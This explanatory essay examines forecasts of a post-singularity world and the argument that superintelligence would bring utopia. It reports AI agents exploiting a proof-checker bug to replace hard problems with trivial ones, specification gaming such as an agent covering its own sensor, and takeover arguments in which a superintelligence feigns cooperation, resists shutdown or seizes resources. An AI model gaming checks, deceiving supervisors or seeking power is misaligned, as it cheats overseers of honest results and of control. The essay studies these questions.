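Competition makes it possible to predict outcomes without knowing much about how the competitors think. Suppose that two kinds of program start out equally common, and that one grows in number by 5 per cent a year and the other by 10 per cent. After a century there are about 105 of the faster-growing kind for every one of the slower. Hanson has used similar reasoning to make formal predictions about life after a singularity. Clemmensen (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, enjoyed Hanson's paper but objected that its assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives, though reasonable, lacked support. Such predictions also require real competitors, and Bostrom suspected that there might not be any. A single power with no rival could forbid the faster-growing kind to multiply.

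### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom thought that people might be able to predict much more than expansion and competition. He offered what he called the track hypothesis, which runs as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or will themselves become it, so they should be able to influence its values.
2. It will keep its most fundamental values. Bostrom thought it a mistake to expect a very intelligent being to rebel in favour of some worthier goal.
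3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values.
4. Only a fairly small number of values are plausible, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.
5. Each of these values defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible.
6. Once events are on the track towards an attractor, they will continue until they reach it.

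A forecaster would therefore study the values of the people likely to build the machine and work out what the world would look like if those people got everything they wanted. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values that nobody intended. The hypothesis depends on its makers being able to avoid such mistakes, which is a large question in its own right.

Suppose the winning value is the total amount of pleasure. The hypothesis then predicts that the superintelligence will gather matter from an ever larger region of space and rearrange it into whatever structures feel the most pleasure. Forests, cities and human bodies would survive only if nothing else made from the same material felt more pleasure. If the hypothesis is right, knowing the winning value would therefore let us predict a lot about the distant future, including that a world devoted to pleasure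 may not resemble the places people enjoy today.

Nobody knows what those structures would be. They might be a few planet-sized minds or trillions of tiny ones, depending on how physical processes give rise to feelings, which is also unknown. People today also cannot imagine what the most intense possible bliss would feel like. Bostrom conceded both points and said that in this sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he insisted that people might still predict many aspects of how posthumans would behave.

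Even a simple goal can be less definite than it sounds. Bostrom also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. The number depends on how small a bench can be and still count as a bench. If every dimension shrinks to a tenth, the same wood makes a thousand times as many. People agree well enough about what a park bench is in ordinary life, where nobody has a reason to make tiny ones, and the same is probably true of words such as "pleasure" and "welfare". Two people whose values lead to the same choices today could therefore want a superintelligence to create entirely different universes.

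The fifth step is the weakest because it assumes that values are quantities to maximise, and many are not. For example, someone who values keeping promises doesn't want to maximise the number of kept promises in the universe. A superintelligence whose makers cared mainly about letting people run their own lives might not steer the world toward any particular future, so forecasters would again have to predict what people do with their freedom.

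### Where prediction breaks down

A forecaster can predict an agent's success from its goals only if the forecaster has described those goals correctly. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which researchers set a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group. Some agents then pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott.

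Forecasters would have predicted the cheats' success if they had described the goal as satisfying the checker. If they had described it as proving the conjectures, they would have been wrong about both the result and the moves. Neither description would have led them to expect a boycott. The case shows how easily observers can mistake a system's real goal, but it doesn't show how a superintelligence would behave, because these agents were far from superintelligent.

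Some processes also have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to run them. Genewein and colleagues use data compression as an example. For any file, there is a shortest program that reproduces it exactly. Shorter programs can reproduce it only roughly, and nobody can know how good the rough copies will be without running the programs, from the shortest upwards. Because compressing data well and predicting it well are closely related abilities, they argue that this unpredictability carries over to AI. They suspect that, for many problems of interest, people could not foresee how good an approximate solution a superintelligence would find.

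That result rules out general guarantees but not forecasts from experience. Curves that relate the performance of AI models to computing power, when fitted to small models, have often predicted the scores of much larger models in the same family very accurately, though in other settings they have failed. Extrapolation is especially risky when nobody understands the mechanism behind the trend. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate, remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He thought that forecasters had done much the same with population, then energy use, then the expansion into space, moving to a new curve whenever the old one flattened.

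Forecasts can also fail because the forecaster lacks the necessary concepts. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if engineers trained a modern AI model on as much text as usual, but limited it to knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has a complete theory of what such models can discover. But people trying to forecast the world after a singularity could also lack the concepts they need, even if they are very intelligent.

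The same thought experiment can also support Hanson. Genewein and colleagues use it to support the hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier", which holds that machines trained mainly on human writing cannot get beyond human concepts. If the barrier is real, such machines might think faster and remember more than people, but people would recognise their ideas. If machines do get past it, they will have to test their new ideas against the physical world, often at the speed of ordinary experiments. People would then have at least some time to learn the new ideas, though they might have to choose which ones.

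### The view from 1750

These claims can be tested against the industrial revolution. Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity has already happened, during the industrial revolution and the long nineteenth century, and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, the old constraints of distance fell away, and markets and bureaucracies became huge systems for processing information that treated people as expendable. Shalizi calls this idea a "semi-crank pet notion". The industrial revolution doesn't meet the usual definition of a singularity, because no mind surpassed the human one, unless large organisations count. Damien Sullivan made a case for counting them in 1998, pointing to products such as the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understands. Even if they don't count, the industrial revolution is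 still a useful test of the unpredictability claim, because the change was enormous.

A well-informed person in 1750 could have foreseen some of the effects of industrialization. Steam engines had been pumping water out of English mines for almost forty years, and people plainly wanted cheaper cloth, quicker journeys and children who survived. An observer could reasonably have guessed that if engines improved, people would use them for these purposes, and that states with better weapons would use them against states without. Some numerical forecasts were possible too. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin estimated that the population of Britain's American colonies was doubling about every twenty-five years and would overtake England's within a century, as it did. He could also explain the growth, since cheap land allowed people to marry early.

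Much else could not have been predicted in 1750, including the telegraph, the germ theory of disease, mass trade unions and the First World War. Knowledge of physical limits would have helped less than it does now, because physicists did not yet know how much useful work an engine can get from heat, or that nothing travels faster than light. The question most like the one about utopia was how much of the new wealth would reach the people who worked the machines, and it was among the hardest. Even someone who correctly predicted great wealth could not have answered it from knowledge of the machines alone.

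People in 1750 could not have predicted the telegraph or trade unions, but a patient teacher in 1900 could have explained the telegraph to a visitor from 1750, and probably trade unions as well. This fits Hanson's view better than the goldfish comparison.

This test is lenient, however, because with hindsight it is easy to credit the observer of 1750 with the guesses that came true and forget the others that would have seemed equally sensible. The industrial revolution also took several generations, so people could revise their forecasts as they went. Vinge responded to such comparisons by arguing that the human mind was flexible enough to accommodate past changes, but that the coming one would very likely be a larger kind of change.

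### Which claims have the best support

The table ranks claims about the world after a singularity from best to worst supported. Most are conditional, and the last column shows how each is most likely to fail.

| Claim | Support | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Basic physical limits, such as the speed of light, will still hold | Very strong | Present physics could be wrong |
| People will not be able to predict a superintelligence's exact moves | Strong | Some situations are so simple that everyone knows the best move |
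| A superintelligence with a known, attainable goal and no equal opponent will probably reach it | Strong, if the conditions hold | People may have misdescribed the goal |
| Where many agents compete, those that spread fastest will become the most common | Fairly strong, if there is competition | A single power could suppress it |
| People could understand the main features of the new world if someone explained them | Moderate | Events could outrun the explanations, or the new ideas could be beyond people |
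| The world will settle into one of a few tracks | Weak | Values may not be things to maximise, or several may have to share the world |
| Nearly everyone will live well | No stronger than the case that whoever holds power will want this and manage it | The powerful may want something else |
| Particular inventions, customs and institutions will exist | Very weak | Small accidents and new ideas can change them all |
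| Nobody can know anything useful in advance | Weakest | The claims at the top of the table already contradict it |

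## The argument that a singularity would bring utopia

People who expect a singularity to end death and want rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it needs four premises:

1. A superintelligence would have the power to end disease, ageing and scarcity.
2. That power would serve people's good, whether the machine itself or its owners directed it.
3. The benefits would reach nearly everyone.
4. The resulting life would be good, and it would last.

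Any of these could be false while the others are true. A company might sell a cure for ageing at a price few people could afford, and a machine able to cure everyone might pursue some other goal. A medical breakthrough would therefore support only the first premise.

### What Kurzweil, Amodei and Altman claim

Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). In a critical chapter titled *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker reports that Kurzweil expects the singularity to end poverty, disease and want, and to let people live as long as they like. Kurzweil also plans to recreate his father, who died in 1970, from 50 boxes of papers, some DNA and the memories of people who knew him.

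Nearly all of Kurzweil's evidence concerns the first premise. He argues that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He also predicts that humans will merge with machines. This partly answers doubts about the second premise, because people who became the superintelligence would not depend on it to care about them, though people who did not merge still would.

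Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful case in his 2024 essay, also called *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he calls "the Singularity". But he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, which is probably fast enough to count as a singularity in the ordinary sense. His forecasts include the defeat of most cancer and mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

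Amodei is more confident that AI will lead to new inventions than that their benefits will be widely shared. His essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, so he assumes the second premise. On the third, he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and he calls economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world a "dream scenario". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace. He defends part of the fourth premise by pointing out that people enjoy swimming and video games even though others are better at them, but he admits that nobody has worked out how people would earn a living once machines did nearly everything more cheaply.

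Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gives a shorter and more optimistic version of the argument in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that the takeoff had already begun, that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s, and that with both "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. His brief mention of good governance has to cover most of the second and third premises. He recommends solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and preventing any single person, company or country from controlling it, but he does not predict that anyone will manage either step. On the fourth premise, he argues that people adapt, since a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, yet the people who do them find them important.

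Altman and Amodei both sell the technology they praise. Amodei says he usually talks about its dangers instead, partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist. Their hedges probably deserve more weight than their promises, because hedges do less to attract customers and investors.

### Amodei's call for slower development

Amodei has since put much more stress on the conditions. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word, this time to mark the level at which he worries about civilisation. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to wield such power. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for slower development.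 It proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

This does not mean that Amodei has given up the first premise, since someone who thought AI could do very little would have no reason to slow it down. But around 60 million people die every year, so if AI could soon defeat most diseases, a delay would mean many deaths that could have been prevented. Amodei must think that haste puts even more at risk. As the head of a leading AI company, he might also gain from rules that hold back its competitors. His call for a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the idea of a rapture, which would need no such political work.

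### Waiting for experiments

Amodei's essay also gives one of the clearest accounts of why superintelligence would not transform the world overnight. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow gains little from cleverer staff. Besides the slowness of the physical world, he lists four other things that could hold intelligence back:

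- missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them;
- complexity, which makes some systems impossible to predict far ahead;
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power even though it works;
- the laws of physics.

Max More had made the same point about experiments in the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas. He was a founder of the Extropian movement, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

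Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time, and treats only the laws of physics as absolute. A clever enough AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator.

Amodei thinks biology has a lot of room to speed up because, by his estimate, more than half of its progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, many AIs could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes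 that AI could make them at least ten times as often. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but doubts that a hundred years could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others and many fail the first time.

The CRISPR example is less impressive than it looks, because the clue was obvious only in hindsight. Bacteria have many curious features, most of which probably lead to nothing useful, and finding out which ones matter takes experiments as well as insight.

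Amodei has a good answer about clinical trials, at least for some diseases. Trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect a benefit. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Treatments for ageing would still need very long trials, so Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test that shows how fast someone is ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment early. Even so, he concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

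### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse try to calculate how far AI could speed up technology as a whole. They start from "AI research effort", the thinking that AI systems contribute to research, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. They estimate that running an AI of a given ability becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5 times. Together, these would let AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so the growth rate for AI would be about 600 times as high.

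More researchers do not produce proportionally more progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate work, and $\beta$ at 2.4, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With $S$ fixed, this is the equation Sandberg used for the growth of knowledge, with $\phi$ equal to −1.4. That is far below the value of 1 at which growth can sustain itself, so all the acceleration must come from more research effort.

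Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires technology to advance ten times as fast for ten years. Raising the pace tenfold takes $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Because ideas get harder to find, sustaining that pace requires effort to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies the effort by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold.

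MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will easily exceed this threshold. In their conservative scenario, power shortages stop companies from scaling up training runs before AI matches human research effort, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which the equation converts to more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, it grows about a hundred-trillion-fold.

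These figures assume that research requires only thinking. If thinking instead supplies 70 per cent of what research needs, and physical work and equipment supply the rest but do not grow, the same method raises the required increase in thinking from about 620-fold to roughly 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a required increase of 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

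However, that calculation assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, following a suggestion by Phil Trammell, they try a harsher assumption, in which AI researchers quickly finish everything that can be done in parallel and then mostly wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only about thirteenfold. That barely exceeds the tenfold speedup they need, and it doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear on this assumption. Their conclusion therefore depends much more on how research works than on how fast AI grows, and nobody has good measurements of how research works at such extreme levels of effort.

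MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that scientists with almost unlimited thinking time would design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that overall progress does not depend on the slowest field. Even if medicine made no progress, advances in mathematics, computer science and other fields could add up to a century's worth.

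Their estimate may still hold given that last argument, but the argument does not help the case for utopia. A century of progress that left out medicine would not cure any diseases. They list drug development among the areas where progress would be less explosive, because its experiments are slow and expensive. The first premise needs rapid progress in particular fields, and AI may speed up some of those fields the least.

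### Whether the easy gains run out

Later data support Hanson's objection that designers make the easy improvements first. According to Becker, economists at Stanford and MIT found in 2020 that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. Across the whole economy, they found research to be over forty times less productive than in the 1930s. By their figures, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

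MacAskill and Moorhouse take their value for $\beta$ from this same study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues. Their 620-fold figure already accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so citing the study against them would count that difficulty twice. Becker concludes that research effort cannot keep growing exponentially, and he would be right if only people could do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect machines to supply the extra effort. The two sides largely agree about the past but disagree about whether AI can replace researchers.

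Becker's criticism is a bigger problem for Kurzweil, who treats acceleration as a law of history. Kurzweil plots milestones from the first living cells to the internet and finds that they come at shorter and shorter intervals. Becker replies that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will cluster near the present. Kurzweil's list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the pattern.

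Kurzweil knows that each technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new one to replace it each time, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Becker points out that nothing guarantees a replacement. The top speed of human travel rose from about 35 miles an hour on horseback to 24,816 on Apollo 10's return from the Moon in May 1969, and nobody has gone faster since. Some of Kurzweil's predictions have already failed. He said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. He also expected scanners to show the workings of the living brain in fine detail during the 2020s, but their resolution in 2024 was not much better than in 2000.

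The failed forecast about brain scans matters less than Becker suggests, because AI has improved enormously without copying the brain. His point about returns to computing power is a stronger objection to the first premise. In a 2022 study, researchers at MIT and the University of Brasília found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in tasks such as predicting the weather and protein folding. If each doubling brings the same small gain, a ten-million-fold increase brings about 23 such gains. That might be enough to design a new drug, but not to make every problem in medicine easy.

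### Robots and scarcity

Ending scarcity requires factories, mines and power stations as well as ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could build all of these, and more robots too. A humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work around five times as many hours as an employee who earns $50,000 a year. If it did the job equally well, its work would be worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 for power, computing and repairs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another.

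Today's robots are nowhere near good enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that in everyday settings they are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. The calculation also assumes the work stays worth $250,000, but its value would fall as robots became common. Still, energy would not limit the expansion for a long time. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans with solar panels could supply a hundred times current use. Since a factory can also test a new robot in an afternoon, great material wealth looks easier to achieve than an end to ageing.

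### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil and Amodei both think that people alive today might live for centuries even if no single treatment stops ageing. Medicine would only have to improve fast enough. Suppose that someone can expect to live another $L$ years, and that medical progress adds $a$ years to this expectation every year. Each year that passes uses up one year, so after $t$ years the person has

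$$L - (1 - a)t$$

years left. For a 70-year-old who can expect another 15 years:

| Years added each year ($a$) | How long the 15 years last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 years |
| 0.2 | about 19 years |
| 0.8 | 75 years |
| 1 or more | They never run out |

The point at which $a$ reaches 1 is called longevity escape velocity, and its timing could determine whether the 70-year-old survives. If $a$ stays at 0.2 for ten years, they will have 7 years left, and a jump to 1.5 would then save them. A jump after twenty years would probably be too late.

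In 2024 Kurzweil told an audience that diligent people would reach longevity escape velocity by 2029. Asked whether anyone there would live to be five hundred, he answered, "Absolutely." Amodei thinks that a lifespan of 150 might give people enough time to reach escape velocity, but says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

Amodei supports his figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the twentieth century, so a century's progress made in a decade might double it again. That increase was 0.35 years per year, and ten times as much would be 3.5, well above escape velocity. But as Amodei acknowledges, most of the past gain came from saving children. Americans who had reached 65 gained only about six years of life expectancy over the century, or 0.06 years per year. Ten times that is 0.6, which would be wonderful but is still below escape velocity.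 If progress stayed that fast, a 65-year-old with 18 years left would live another 45 years on average and die at about 110.

Amodei's forecast therefore needs a new kind of medicine that slows ageing itself. As evidence that this is possible, he notes that drugs have extended the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent and that some turtles live for 200 years. The rats are the better evidence, since the lifespan of turtles is a poor guide to what a human body can do.

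Even with a complete cure for ageing, people would still die from accidents, murder and new diseases. If everyone had a one in a thousand chance of dying each year, about 61 per cent would survive five hundred years, and about 37 per cent would survive a thousand.

### The evidence in 2026

Altman predicted in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring AI systems able to produce new insights. He was right about mathematics. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a set of extremely hard problems, and the best AI solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set by September 2026.

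In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can verify those proofs themselves. OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. A checked proof can still be unimportant, or prove something slightly different from what mathematicians wanted to know. Mathematics also needs no experiments, and nearly everyone in this debate expects AI to advance fastest in such fields.

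The evidence from biology is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article in The New York Times, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case gives some support to Amodei's view that AI can find connections in what biologists already know, but it also fits the objection that someone has to do years of laboratory work first.

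Independent tests of AI as a researcher are still rare. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, and newer models may do better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation starts only once AI can do almost all of a researcher's thinking.

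The most important medical evidence cannot exist yet, because an anti-ageing drug designed by an AI in January 2026 would have had at most nine months of testing by October.

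## Would a superintelligence want what is good for people?

A superintelligence that could end disease and scarcity might use its power for something else. The second premise of the argument for utopia is that it would use that power for people's good. Defenders of this premise give three reasons. Greater intelligence may bring better morals. The makers of a machine may give it their own values unless they blunder. Current training methods already produce AI systems that are mostly helpful.

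### Intelligence and morality

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that if Kant was right, and more intelligent minds are also more rational, an intelligence explosion would improve machines' morals along with their abilities, and people could expect the resulting superintelligence to be kind. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) points out that anyone who argues that superintelligence is dangerous has to assume that this is wrong.

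Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a machine could know everything about human suffering and have no wish to prevent it.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a similar idea the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It might learn a lot about people, since they walk on the beach and disturb the sand, but it would have no reason to care about them.

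The thesis could be true even if Kant is right, because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner who books all his dental surgery for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if full rationality includes a moral sense, a machine might lack that sense and still outwit everyone.

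Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible. Neither version shows that engineers are likely to build such an agent. Most of what people write is meaningful, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish, because people choose the letters with a purpose. The thesis implies that a superintelligence isn't guaranteed to behave well, but it leaves open how likely it is to do so.

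A very moral machine would not necessarily be good for people either. It might conclude that the Earth should support a larger number of happier minds. Yudkowsky accepted this possibility in 1998, but he has since become the best-known advocate of the view that a superintelligence would probably have goals nobody wanted and would kill everyone.

### What makers want and what they get

In 1998 Bostrom expected a superintelligence to share its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about calculating digits of pi than one that values human welfare. If he is right, engineers would need great skill to achieve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend.

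Some alignment failures happen because trainers can reward only what they can measure. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Other failures appear only when the situation changes. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned to value the keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

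Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow into a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He also notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and understand what people mean by an instruction.

His test case is a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with this sole aim. The model proposed sensible research. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

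This is good evidence against the old fear that a powerful machine would follow instructions too literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do. Thorstad's test measures understanding, and the second premise also requires the machine to care about what is good for people. A con artist can explain exactly why fraud is wrong, and an AI with other aims would have good reason to give the same answer as GPT-4o.

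### Useful means to almost any end

Bostrom argued that a machine that does not care about people probably wouldn't leave them alone, because agents with very different final goals tend to need the same means, including survival, better technology and more resources. He called this tendency instrumental convergence. Even an AI with the limited goal of making exactly 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check its count, so long as it had no better use for them.

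*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a more familiar example. Human beings evolved without any special interest in what lies a hundred metres underground, but they dig enormous pits there because many of the things they want contain metal. In the same way, an AI whose goals had nothing to do with the Earth's surface might still want the minerals, water and energy that people need. People might also try to switch it off, which would give it a reason to stop them.

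Thorstad thinks this reasoning conflates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The usefulness of power would make an AI a danger to everyone only if the AI cared very little about such things.

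In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to establish how much of the reasoning survives when someone states it precisely. The simplest case is a choice between two positions, where the first makes available a set of outcomes $A$ and the second a smaller set $B$, all of which $A$ also contains. If $u$ measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal, then

$$\max_{x \in A} u(x) \geq \max_{x \in B} u(x)$$

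This holds for every possible goal, because an agent in the first position can still choose any option available in the second. For example, a traveller with a car and a passport can do at least as well as one with only a car.

Tarsney proves that the best option in many choices depends on the agent's goals, just as a traveller choosing between a car and a passport needs to know where she is going. No general measure of power ranks all of an agent's options, so a forecaster who knows only that an agent is rational often cannot predict what it will do. Near-absolute power is an exception because it makes almost every outcome available, and so serves almost every goal better than the alternatives. A superintelligence is the kind of agent most likely to have the chance to take such power.

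Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by treating the goals as random. Developers try hard to ensure that real AI systems' goals are not random, and Tarsney says it is unclear how difficult that will be. For both Thorstad and Tarsney, then, much depends on whether training works.

### The case that training will fail

Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The condition about current techniques matters because they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

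Their argument starts from how companies make modern AI systems. Engineers use gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the system performs well. They do not write down the system's goals. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another part of the book's supplement, describes the result as "a mostly-working answer" that no engineer chose. So good performance in training shows only that the system's goals, whatever they are, led to good behaviour there.

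Soares explained the danger on the podcast Clearer Thinking by comparing training to evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily because sweet and fatty foods were hard to find. Once people could make biscuits and crisps, the same taste made many of them ill. The taste had never been a desire for health, but nobody could have told the difference until technology gave people new options. A superintelligence would have far more new options than people did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the drives that had made a machine helpful would similarly stop benefiting people, and that it would then seek resources and power at their expense because these are useful for almost any goal, a tendency called instrumental convergence.

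Several critics think that evolution is a poor model for AI training. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope criticises Yudkowsky's use of it. He argues that evolution could change human behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain, which then learns for itself, whereas developers adjust the whole system that produces an AI's behaviour. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding animals for a purpose, as when breeders wanted friendly dogs and mostly got them.

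The comparison with breeding is more hopeful but far from reassuring. Breeders who wanted dogs with flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders have also always been much cleverer than their dogs, so no dog could work out what the breeder wanted and behave well only until the breeder had chosen, as a superintelligence might.

Another objection is that an AI might never have the kind of goals the argument needs. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things, though the reviewer concedes that newer research might suggest this is starting to happen. Companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents that pursue long projects without help, so some systems will probably behave as if they wanted things, whether or not capability requires it.

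In *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier found many of the book's premises poorly explained. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she narrowed her objection to the story's reliance on a radical break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it. The book's fictional AI acquires the desire and ability to escape practically overnight. If AI systems instead improve gradually, engineers can study the failures of weaker systems and correct them. Collier acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe their case depends on such a break.

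Gradual progress would help a lot, but at some point a system would still become able to defeat the people supervising it, and nobody could safely test how it behaves with that ability. Bostrom had warned that an agent might cooperate only until it expected turning on people to serve its goal better. Good behaviour in weaker systems is therefore useful evidence mainly about systems that are still too weak to defeat their supervisors.

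Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, concluded in its review that the book's thesis remains unproven. The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These are good reasons to reject the book's near-certainty, but they give little support to the second premise, because the lack of proof that alignment will fail doesn't show that it will work.

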